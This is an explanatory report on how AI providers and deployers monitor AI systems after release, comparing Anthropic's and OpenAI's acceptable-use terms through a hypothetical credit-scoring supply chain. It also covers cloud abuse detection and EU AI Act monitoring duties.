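# Monitoring AI after release: how providers watch for misuse by deployers, what acceptable-use terms require, and how feedback-loop bias is found and repaired

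## Who supplies the AI, who deploys it, and what each can see

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves, and what people do with it, once it is in real use. Companies also test AI models before release, but mostly in controlled settings, and the same model can give different answers to the same input. A good test result therefore does not show for certain how a system will behave among real customers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drawing on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. They found broad agreement that monitoring is needed but very little settled practice for doing it.

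AI is hard to monitor partly because the organisation that makes a model is often not the one that uses it on people. A bank, an employer or a police force may rely on a product that one company built around another's model, and each of the three holds a different part of the record.

### AI as a service

Training an advanced model takes data, computing power and scarce expertise, so most organisations that want one rent access to somebody else's, an arrangement known as AI as a service. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. The customer's software sends a request to the provider's application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program can call on another. The request contains an input and an instruction, such as a photograph and a command to find every face in it. No one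 at the provider needs to be involved, because its system automatically checks that the account is genuine and has permission, runs the model on the input and returns the result for the customer's product to use.

Javadi and colleagues wrote about services such as face recognition and translation. Language models work the same way, but they usually take text as input and handle a far wider range of tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes people who chat with Claude on its website from businesses that reach the model through their own programs, the kind of use relevant here.

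Providers bill by use, so they keep some record of each request, whatever its purpose. They also sell to almost anyone. Cobbe, Veale and Singh note in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that providers typically make few checks, if any, on who a customer is or what it intends, and that smaller customers sign a standard contract. The models are general, so one customer may use an object-recognition service to run a warehouse while another uses the same service for video surveillance.

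### The supply chain, and a lender in it

In a hypothetical lending example, the *model provider* is a laboratory that trains a general language model and offers it through an API. The *system provider* is a software company that builds the model into a credit-scoring tool and sells the tool under its own name. The *deployer* is a lender that uses the tool to help decide who gets a loan. The *end user* is the loan officer who enters an application. The *affected person* is the loan applicant, who never uses the tool but whose score influences the lender's decision.

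The arrangement is plausible. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that outside suppliers had implemented a third of the AI uses in the sector, up from 17% in 2022. General models of the kind the laboratory sells accounted for 17% of all uses, though these figures are now two years old.

When the officer submits an application, the tool adds the software company's instructions and sends both to the laboratory's model. The model returns an assessment, the company's code turns it into a score, and the lender uses the score and its lending policy to approve or reject the application. Each party sees little beyond its own part of this process.

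| Party | Role | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Model provider | Requests, the model's outputs, the account that sent them | Which loans the lender grants and who repays |
| Software company | System provider | Its own instructions and code, the scores | How the laboratory trained the model; what the lender does with a score, unless the lender reports back |
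| Lender | Deployer | Applications, scores, decisions, repayment by approved borrowers | The model and the instructions around it |
| Loan applicant | Affected person | The decision | The score, the model, how other applicants fared |

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of each party's view the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, but no one beyond that. They object to much current policy on this basis, because managing a system's risk requires knowing both how the model was built and where it is being used. The provider knows how it was built and the deployer knows where it is used, but in many cases no single organisation knows enough about both to assess the risk reliably. For example, the laboratory cannot foresee every way its many customers will use the model, and the lender cannot check whether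 the model suits lending.

The same gap appears with *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a company places in front of whatever the user types. Each company along the chain can add one. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only its own, though all the prompts act on the model together. If the laboratory's prompt and the software company's interact badly, the lender will notice odd scores but be unable to trace the cause.

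Parts that seem reasonable separately can also combine to produce a result nobody intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A company database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. A passing complaint has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file. An audit of the language model alone would find nothing wrong, because the model responded sensibly to the input it received.

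Real supply chains are more complicated than a row of four parties. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents, starting from 36 large model providers, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their map leaves out private deals, so the full network is larger. They call it a network because firms hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. A firm that fills several roles sees more, which reduces the problem, but the problem grows when many firms share the work because responsibility is then split among them.

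The *model host* runs the model on its servers, and it need not be the firm that trained it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes the case of Mistral, a French laboratory whose Mistral Large model Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. Requests to the hosted model then go to Microsoft. Some laboratories publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. If the software company in the example ran such a model on its own machines, the laboratory would have no requests to look at. The laboratory in the example hosts its own model, which makes monitoring easier.

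### Rule-breaking, and unfairness within the rules

One thing that can go wrong after release is that a deployer breaks a rule. For example, a lender might feed the tool data that the contract forbids, or let it refuse applicants automatically when the terms require a human decision. This is misuse, whether or not anyone intended it, and at least in principle someone can compare what the lender did with what it agreed to do.

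The other failure can occur even when the lender and the software company follow every term: the tool still scores one group of applicants unfairly. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to offering "one-size-fits-all" AI services when what counts as fair depends on context. A model that treats groups acceptably when it summarises news may not do so when it assesses borrowers, and the laboratory never tuned it for one lender's customers. Cobbe and colleagues observe that if a face-recognition service performs badly on some demographic groups, every application that relies on it has the same weakness, and the companies downstream may not know until they notice something strange.

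This kind of unfairness can also get worse through a feedback loop, even if no one changes the system. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data or the people it later assesses.

The laboratory may see signs of rule-breaking in the requests it receives. But unfairness within the rules shows up, if at all, in what happens to applicants as a group, and the laboratory has no record of that.

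### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort the information that monitoring needs into three kinds, according to what it describes and who usually has it.

*Integration and model usage* covers how a model is built into products and how much it is used there, including the total volume of requests, their breakdown by industry or region, and the minutes of downtime per month. Model hosts usually hold this information. In the example, the host is the laboratory, which can tell that the software company's account sends many requests and that they come from the financial sector.

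*Application usage* is information about what happens inside a particular product, such as the purpose of a request, the other tools the application can operate, and the logs of what users typed. The application developer, here the software company, usually holds this information. The model host also receives much of it, but customers often expect the host not to inspect or use it.

A laboratory can still learn a good deal about how customers use its model by analysing its traffic. Anthropic (2026) studied anonymised transcripts from November 2025, some of them from its API. It had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about them, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. The laboratory in the example could learn this way that a customer is assessing loan applications, but not whether the assessments were fair, because the transcript ends before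 the lender decides anything.

*Impacts and incidents* are the effects of AI use in the world, including harms and near misses. No single party naturally holds all this information, and Stein and colleagues suggest that outside sources, such as incident databases, surveys of affected people and economic statistics, are usually more useful than company reports. The lender has repayment records and complaints, and an applicant knows about one refusal, but a journalist or regulator who compares many refusals may know more than either. But the category also includes counts of declined requests and closed accounts, which only companies can supply, and Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to publish these counts could tempt a company to detect less misuse.

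They mainly argue that the three kinds of information are far more useful together. Suppose the laboratory sees a jump in requests from the software company, the software company knows that the jump followed a new version of the scoring tool, and the lender finds that refusals rose in the same month among applicants from one district. Together these facts are a reason to examine the new version, even though each alone could be taken for sales growth, a routine update or chance variation.

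Several obstacles make it hard to link these data. Users put personal details into their requests and expect privacy. Sector-by-sector figures may show competitors gaps in the market. Rao and colleagues add that the law may forbid a company to share activity logs containing personal data without consent, and that a provider may have promised its business customers not to share. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should collect some of the data and link it themselves, since companies have limited reason to share it publicly. That may be right for economy-wide risks, but it would not help much with a single lender's scoring tool, because only the parties to the contract hold the details.

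### Why a provider might monitor, and why it might prefer not to

Javadi and colleagues introduced the idea that a provider of AI services could examine its customers' patterns of use for signs that justify a closer look. They give several reasons a provider might do this. The first is reputation, since a provider does not want its name on a product that causes a scandal. Providers also write terms of service, and some monitoring is the obvious way to learn that a customer may be breaching them. They have a valuable model to protect from customers who try to copy it through repeated requests, and they may expect stricter legal requirements later. Javadi and colleagues also make a moral argument that a company that profits from selling powerful models cheaply and at scale, and whose model is central to the customer's product, should take some interest in the result.

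There were early signs of such interest. By 2019 Google had declined to sell face recognition as a service and Microsoft had refused to supply it to a police force. Companies now describe more systematic practices. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reviews the safety frameworks that leading developers have published. Many mention using request logs and classifiers (programs that sort content automatically) to detect misuse, and about half describe a dedicated process for investigating incidents. These are the companies' own public accounts, and they do not show how often anyone investigates a business customer. Some participants in the NIST workshops reported that many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms at all. Their remarks are anonymous and come from notes, so they are weak evidence of how common this neglect is.

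Providers also have practical reasons not to monitor, starting with the fact that customers may not accept it. A lender whose applications contain salaries and debts has good reason to object if a laboratory two contracts away reads them, and a provider that insists may lose the sale. Monitoring also costs money for storage, processing and staff, and one NIST participant said that customers have no reason to pay for it unless they want it. Javadi and colleagues think billing records could keep the extra cost down. That seems plausible for tracking the number and timing of requests, but much less so for reading their content.

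Javadi and colleagues argue that liability law may discourage providers from monitoring their customers. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that passively stores material for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but must act quickly once it does know. A provider that monitors its customers may therefore learn of misuse that it then has a duty to act on. I think the argument is weaker than it looks, because Javadi and colleagues themselves doubt that AI providers qualify for the protection. Running a model is hardly passive storage, and a provider that never had the protection cannot lose it by monitoring. The argument also describes EU law as it stood in 2020, and the EU AI Act has since made some monitoring after release compulsory.

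A large provider has many customers and depends little on any one of them, while each customer may depend on it heavily. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers use this advantage to secure contracts that let them control how customers use their services, and withdraw those services, while disclaiming responsibility for what the services do. Such a provider can reserve the right to monitor without accepting any duty to do so.

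Most of these motives concern rule-breaking. If a lender follows the laboratory's terms but still treats a group of applicants unfairly, the laboratory has no breach to find, and the public is more likely to blame the lender than a model supplier it has never heard of. The lender has the stronger reason to look for unfairness, but it cannot see inside the model. At the NIST workshops, participants repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the findings. Rao and colleagues list both as open questions.

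## Writing acceptable-use terms that divide the duties

Acceptable-use terms are the contract rules under which a provider forbids some uses of its AI and attaches conditions to others. They are also the main way to divide duties among companies that each see only part of how the AI is used. The drafter must decide which uses to prohibit, which to allow on conditions, who checks that customers meet those conditions, who passes the rules on to end users, and how sure of a breach the provider must be before it acts.

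Developers have made these choices very differently. In 2024 Kevin Klyman compared the acceptable-use policies of 30 AI developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. Disclosure may have improved since then, because about half of the leading developers in the review of safety frameworks mentioned earlier described a dedicated process for investigating incidents. But a safety framework is a different kind of document, and describing a process doesn't show that a developer carries it out.

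Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their terms in autumn 2026. They often solved the same drafting problems differently, which makes the two policies useful to compare.

### Whom the terms bind

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. Anthropic names four groups: people who use its own apps, developers and businesses on its API, customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of products that include Claude. Cornelißen (2026) points out to German product teams in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a firm using Claude through Amazon or Google therefore has the same obligations as a direct customer.

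*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new wording of Anthropic's acceptable-use terms. The September 2025 version already covered customers who got access through resellers, and the new list mainly clarifies the position of end users. Anthropic has also added a sentence on agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for what the agent does through browsers and connected systems, so a software company cannot excuse a breach by saying that the agent acted on its own.

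In the lending example, the software company, the lender and the loan officer all count as users. The applicant does not, because he submits nothing to the model. This broad definition can lead to neglected duties, because Anthropic places most of them on "users" without specifying which user in a chain must perform them. If all three parties must ensure that a person reviews each score, each can assume that another is doing it. The contract between the software company and the lender has to specify who is responsible.

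### What to prohibit outright

Anthropic's "Universal Usage Standards" prohibit certain uses for every user and every purpose. They now have 15 sections, one more than in 2025, covering subjects from weapons and child safety to spam. Human review does not make a prohibited use acceptable.

Anthropic forbids customers to target or track people without their consent, and gives as examples facial recognition and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast who will commit crimes or where. It also forbids them to use Claude to make or suggest a decision to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence someone. A police force therefore cannot comply by having an officer check each suggestion, though it may still use Claude for legal research.

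OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November 2026, by contrast, ban predicting that someone will commit an offence only if the prediction rests solely on the person's traits or on profiling. For other law-enforcement purposes, a customer needs OpenAI's review and approval. This gives OpenAI more discretion to distinguish harmless police projects from dangerous ones, but its staff must examine each project, and outsiders cannot tell from the policy which ones OpenAI will approve.

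An outright ban suits a use that no safeguard would make acceptable, or one that would be acceptable only with a safeguard the provider cannot confirm is in place. For example, a provider might tolerate police software if a careful detective always double-checked its output, but it cannot verify that this happens.

Bans also block uses their drafters did not mean to stop. Anthropic once prohibited all lobbying and campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users had found this an obstacle to policy research and civic education, and the company narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and to the targeting of voters. The 2026 version also drops the general ban on personalised voter targeting. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic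 had already prohibited this in several separate sections, and it has now gathered the rules into one. Drafters can learn from these changes that a ban needs revising as evidence of real misuse comes in, and that customers will find it easier to follow when it is in one place.

Several of the universal bans come close to covering ordinary lending. Anthropic prohibits predatory lending and discrimination based on attributes such as race, gender or disability. It also prohibits customers from scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notification or consent. A credit score is arguably a score of trustworthiness. Anthropic presumably does not mean to ban credit scoring here, since it allows creditworthiness assessments elsewhere in the policy, but a lender that tells applicants about the scoring is less likely to breach the rule. The software company would come closer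 to the prohibited use if it began to feed applicants' social media posts into the tool. OpenAI's equivalent rule has no exception for consent, and covers classifying people by their "personal traits" as well as their social behaviour. A drafter who wants to permit credit scoring can avoid this ambiguity by exempting it by name.

### What to allow on conditions

Credit is one of Anthropic's 11 "High-risk Areas", along with insurance, housing, employment, education and others. It covers approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or rate, and producing a score that someone uses for such a decision. The lender's tool plainly falls within it. Two conditions apply:

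- A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone acts on it. Qualified means having the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the decision.
- The affected person must be clearly told that AI had a part in it, though the lender need not name Claude or Anthropic.

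Customers need not meet the conditions for general information, for internal summaries that are not the final recommendation, or when a system applies a fixed formula and the model exercises no judgement about the individual. The last exclusion would not cover a software company whose code uses a formula to turn the model's assessment of an applicant into a score, because the model has already judged the applicant by the time the formula is applied.

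Another exclusion allows decisions wholly in the person's favour to go ahead without human review in four situations, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. Because loans are not included, a lender that automatically approves its strongest applicants and sends only the doubtful ones to an officer would breach the policy, even though its automatic decisions all favour the applicant.

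The 2026 text also applies the high-risk requirements to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation. In 2025 Anthropic had stated that the requirements covered consumer-facing outputs and not dealings between businesses, so a software company selling to a lender could have argued that its scores were exempt because only a loan officer saw them. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic considers the duties unchanged and only their scope more precise. That may be true for a consumer chatbot, but the change removes the best argument that a maker of credit-scoring tools had for not complying.

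OpenAI's shorter condition forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including credit, without human review. Its policy does not define a qualified reviewer for these areas, and the clause does not require anyone to inform the applicant. Under OpenAI's wording, a lender could argue that an officer who clicks "confirm" on each score has reviewed it. Anthropic's wording makes that harder to argue, but "meaningfully" is still vague. An officer with 300 applications a day may have the authority to change a score but no time to look for a reason to change it. The software company and the lender can make the condition easier to check by agreeing on what the officer sees besides the score, how many cases one officer may handle, and how the tool records officers' changes.

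Neither policy requires anyone to measure whether the scores are fair to different groups. Anthropic's ban on discriminatory practices might cover a tool that scores one group too low, but it is unclear whether an unintended statistical difference counts as "engaging in" discrimination. Companies that want fairness measured have to write that requirement into their own contract.

### Who checks, and who passes the rules on

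A provider can check a customer before granting access, watch how the customer uses the model afterwards, or ask for evidence. According to its changelog, OpenAI originally required developers to submit their applications for review. In October 2022 it stopped making them wait for approval, and two weeks later it dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. Prior approval may not have been practical for a fast-growing number of customers.

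In 2026 OpenAI reinstated prior review and approval for services that let third parties directly access its models. Applications that only use a model to power their own features do not need approval. The credit-scoring tool would therefore not need it under this rule, but the software company might if it also sold lenders direct access to the model.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives model routers and AI gateways as examples of services that need OpenAI's approval. A router sends each request to one of several models, and an organisation manages its access to models through a gateway. According to EconoTimes, approved services must also apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address concerns and align enforcement across their own services. Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026) gives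 much the same list and attributes it to a statement. But OpenAI's published policy contains only the approval requirement. The other duties may be in OpenAI's agreements with approved services. If so, a lender that buys through a gateway should ask the gateway what it has promised to do, because the policy doesn't include those commitments.

The third method, asking for evidence, appears in Anthropic's commercial terms for customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many developers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces these terms in a version dated August 2025. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their identity and their use of the service. This clause is probably the most useful one for conditions like human review, because the requests sent to the model do not by themselves show whether an officer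 read the result. However, it helps only if the customer has kept the records needed to answer.

The same terms show how a provider can make its customer responsible for the customer's own users. The customer "and its Users" may use the service only in compliance with the Usage Policy, and the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. If someone brings a claim against Anthropic because a user broke the policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, an obligation known as an indemnity. The terms limit each side's liability to a year's fees, but the limit does not apply to the indemnity. A software company could therefore owe far more than it paid for the model because one lender broke the policy.

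Terms like these give the software company a strong reason to pass the rules on. A link to the laboratory's policy at the bottom of its own contract would legally bind the lender, but a loan officer is unlikely to follow a rule about "High-risk AI Recommendations" that he has never read. Instructions written for his job would work better, such as a rule that no refusal letter goes out until an officer has opened the file. The software company can also build some rules into the tool, for example by making it withhold the final decision until the officer enters a reason.

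### What the provider may do on suspicion

Under the old policy, Anthropic could throttle, suspend or end a customer's access if it "learned" of a violation, but the new one lets it act if it "suspects" that the customer may have committed one. Anthropic has also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. Rijo considers this important for every customer.

For business customers, the change may be smaller than it appears. The August 2025 commercial terms already allowed Anthropic to suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or any of its users is breaking the policy. That did not require certainty, but suspicion is a lower standard still. Because the commercial terms incorporate the policy, a customer that lost access on weak evidence could argue about which standard applied.

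There is a good case for letting a provider act before it is certain of a breach, because the deployer holds most of the evidence and a provider that had to prove the breach first would often never act. But a false alarm harms others. If the laboratory suspends the software company because of one lender, every other lender using the tool loses it too, and applicants wait. Anthropic's terms exclude its liability for losses from a suspension, but commit it to reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

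A drafter can reduce this drawback by requiring stronger evidence for harsher measures. Suspicion could be enough for a warning or a request for information, while suspension could require reasonable belief. Anthropic's commercial terms already set stricter conditions for termination over a breach, requiring 30 days' notice that describes the breach and gives the customer time to cure it. This protection is limited because Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

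Anthropic's products may refuse a request in real time, but under its 2026 policy a refusal does not by itself indicate a violation. A lender whose fraud team asks about forged payslips, for instance, would not be in violation merely because the request was refused. OpenAI may withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, even if the customer has broken no rule. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal.

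### Buying through a cloud reseller

If the software company reached the model through a service like Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs, a fourth company would join the chain with its own terms. ConductAtlas' *Bedrock third-party model terms apply*, a record from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the AWS terms of October 2026, which say that anyone who uses a third-party model agrees to the terms for that model. The customer therefore has to follow both the developer's terms and AWS's own acceptable-use and responsible-AI policies.

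The seller on Amazon Bedrock depends on the model. Anthropic sells its own models there under its own commercial terms, while AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models and attaches Alibaba's licences to them. Customers therefore have to check, for each model, who may suspend them and whom to ask about a suspension.

A cloud company can also enforce another company's rules. As of April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated classifiers that looked for violations of AWS's policies or the model developer's. When they found a possible violation, AWS might email the account holder with questions. It could suspend a customer who didn't answer, even if the customer had missed the email because nobody was checking that mailbox.

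At that time AWS did not share customers' inputs or outputs with developers, and no person reviewed them, but this soon changed for the most capable models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to send prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS confirmed in its own announcement that Anthropic required this. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to AWS's terms that month, allowing AWS to tell Anthropic about metadata in requests from certain products, such as Claude Code, so that Anthropic could track how customers used those products.

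AWS has since moved the review back inside its own systems. Its documentation now describes sharing data with the developer as a legacy mode. In a newer mode, AWS staff review the content and the developer does not see it. AWS says some developers make such review a condition of access to their models. By August 2026, AWS was keeping all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to detect abuse. For most OpenAI models, it kept only the traffic that its classifiers had flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

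The company with access to a lender's loan applications could therefore have changed twice within a few months without the lender doing anything. The lender's contract with the software company should name the model, its host and everyone who may read the content, and require notice before any of these change. If AWS alone reviews the content, the laboratory depends on AWS to notice and report breaches of its policy, so their agreement becomes part of the monitoring even though the lender never sees it.

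### Models that anyone can download

When a laboratory publishes a model's weights, it can attach a licence with the same prohibitions and conditions as an API policy. Anyone who breaks those conditions may lose permission to use the model and face a lawsuit. On paper, a lender that deploys the model is as firmly bound as it would be under an API contract.

In practice, the laboratory cannot monitor a software company that runs the model on its own servers, because the company sends it no requests. The laboratory also cannot throttle or suspend the company, which has its own copy of the model and can keep running it. The laboratory would learn of a breach only from outside, perhaps from a former employee, a journalist or the company's own advertising. If the company passes a modified copy to another firm, the laboratory may not know that firm exists.

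A host can restore some of this visibility. When a customer uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, for example, the requests go through AWS, which can check them, but no outside company receives them if the customer runs the same model privately. It therefore makes sense to give most of the monitoring duties for a downloadable model to whoever runs it. In the lending example that would be the software company, and the lender should not count on anyone further up the chain to notice its mistakes.

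### Government customers

Anthropic can agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" to suit their public mission and legal authority, if it judges that the restrictions and safeguards are adequate to reduce the potential harms. The clause allowing this does not list any prohibition that Anthropic will never relax. OpenAI also allows case-by-case exceptions for specific partners and uses, but it names some limits that apply to every national-security customer, including rules against mass domestic surveillance and a requirement to preserve human judgement over the use of force.

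These limits have already caused a serious conflict. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February 2026, after the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The designation meant federal contracting officers might face restrictions or closer scrutiny.

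The main argument for the department's position is accountability. Elected officials and courts oversee the armed forces, and the law already limits what they may do. A supplier answers to its shareholders, and if it can forbid lawful uses, it holds a veto over defence policy without a mandate from voters. A practical concern is that a supplier might cut off access during an operation because it suspects a breach.

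On the other hand, a supplier knows where its model fails, and it can reasonably refuse to sell the model for tasks where an error would kill people, such as choosing targets without human control. The law may also permit surveillance that legislators never considered because nobody could analyse so much data before. A company that declines such work does not stop the government from doing it by other means. The practical worry also seems easier to address than the one about accountability, because the company and the government can agree in advance on notice periods and who decides whether a breach has occurred.

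The designation also shows that the provider does not always have more bargaining power. A small lender has to accept a laboratory's standard terms, but a government can refuse them and penalise a company that insists on them. In November 2026 Anthropic's general policy still prohibited weapons development and surveillance without consent, but allowed for individual government contracts.

### Whether private companies should decide

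A version of the department's objection applies well beyond defence. If a few laboratories supply most of the advanced models, their terms can work like legislation for whole industries, but without a vote or a court. The terms can also change quickly, as when Anthropic published its new policy on 8 October and put it into effect five weeks later. Because providers decide on exceptions themselves, a favoured customer may get permission that a competitor does not.

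Acceptable-use terms add to the law and do not replace it, which is a good reply to the objection that private companies should not make such rules. Anthropic tells users to follow local law wherever it conflicts with the high-risk requirements or goes further, and a legislature that dislikes a company's restriction can pass a law about it. Until it does, somebody has to decide whether a lender may refuse applicants automatically. If the AI provider doesn't decide, the lender will, and the lender is also a private company, with a direct interest in the cheaper option. A simpler but weaker reply is that any business may choose what it sells. That is convincing when customers have real alternatives, but much less so when only two or three models can do the job and their providers have similar rules.

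The objection's strength depends on the kind of rule. It is weak against requirements that a competent person check a loan decision or that the applicant know about the AI, because these restrict the lender only slightly and protect someone who had no say in the contract. It is stronger when a provider decides which political campaigns or police methods are legitimate, because citizens reasonably disagree about those questions and have other institutions for settling them. Providers can answer part of the objection by publishing their reasons, giving customers time to adapt and offering an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. These steps would treat customers more fairly, but they would not give the public a say in how providers use their power.

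### Dividing the duties in the lending example

The table below assumes that the laboratory hosts its own model and has terms similar to Anthropic's. Some duties come directly from such terms. The software company and the lender would have to agree between themselves on the others, including measuring outcomes. A contract cannot remove duties that the law imposes on either of them.

| Duty | Who carries it | What the contract should require |
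|---|---|---|
| Set the prohibitions and conditions | Laboratory | Clear published terms and advance notice of changes |
| Check who the customer is and what it intends | Laboratory for the software company; software company for the lender | Truthful answers before access begins, and again if the use changes |
| Pass the rules on | Software company to the lender; lender to its loan officers | Written instructions for the job, not just a link to the laboratory's policy |
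| Make human review possible | Software company | A tool that shows the reasons for a score, lets the officer change it and issues no decision alone |
| Review each recommendation | Lender | A qualified officer with enough time, for approvals as well as refusals |
| Tell applicants about the AI | Lender | A clear notice to every applicant, with wording that the software company helps to supply |
| Keep records | Software company for scores and versions; lender for reviews and decisions | An agreed retention period and a format that both can read |
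| Watch for misuse | Laboratory across its customers; software company across its lenders | A statement of what each may inspect and who may read applicants' data |
| Answer questions about a suspected breach | Software company first, then the lender | A named contact and a deadline |
| Restrict or suspend access | Laboratory for the software company; software company for a single lender | Action against the one lender first where possible, with notice and a way to appeal |
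| Measure results for different groups | Lender supplies outcomes; software company analyses the scores | Regular joint checks, which the laboratory's terms do not require |
| Pay for claims that a breach causes | Lender if it caused the breach; software company towards the laboratory | Matching indemnities, so that the software company does not pay for a lender's breach |

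## What the law requires of providers and deployers after release

A software company and a lender can agree on who collects monitoring data and who pays if something goes wrong, but their legal duties depend on what each company does, and a contract can't transfer them. In the EU, these duties come mainly from the AI Act of 2024. A contract that makes the software company responsible for everything may help the lender recover its losses, but an authority can still fine the lender for neglecting its own duties.

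The Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which are those used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III or as a safety component of a regulated product. Annex III includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the credit-scoring tool is high-risk, but a tool that only detects financial fraud is not. The list also covers hiring software and many police systems.

### When the duties begin

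The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cooley says the amending law entered into force on 27 July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, including the lender's tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

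The Omnibus postpones three sections of the Act, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the technical requirements for them and most duties of providers and deployers. It does not postpone the chapter containing the articles on monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, therefore treats both articles as applicable since August 2026 to AI in some regulated products, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reports.

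For a credit-scoring tool, the better reading is still that monitoring duties start in December 2027. Until the classification rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so there are no high-risk systems to monitor. The Omnibus also exempts providers and deployers of systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless the design later changes significantly. If the software company sells its first copy in 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities, such as the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

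Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the laboratory's model with a newer one might well count, but it is less clear whether an update counts if the laboratory makes it behind its API and the software company changes nothing. The exemption also gives a company a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even when it knows of a fault, because a thorough repair could make the whole Act apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, was still writing guidelines on the related idea of a "substantial modification".

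### The provider's monitoring system and plan

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a *post-market monitoring system*. The provider must actively collect, document and analyse data on how the AI system performs throughout its life, and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also study how it interacts with other AI systems. This analysis could reveal combined failures like that of the workplace mental-health chatbot.

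Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider describes its approach in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation that an authority can request. The Act does not specify how often the provider must measure accuracy or how many borrowers it must follow.

The Commission was due to settle some of this by February 2026 in an implementing act with a binding template for the plan, but the Omnibus removed that power. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The Omnibus describes this template as voluntary and argues that providers will be freer to fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable for a company with an established quality system, but a small software company may have wanted a form to fill in, and it will get one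 only three months before the rules apply to it.

Banks and other financial institutions that provide their own credit-scoring systems may build the monitoring into plans they already keep under financial law, if the protection is equivalent. The software company could do this only if it were itself a regulated financial institution.

### What the deployer must do

The lender has fewer duties, but they are its own. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists them:

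- It must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- It must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider.
- It must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as it controls them, for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
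- It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

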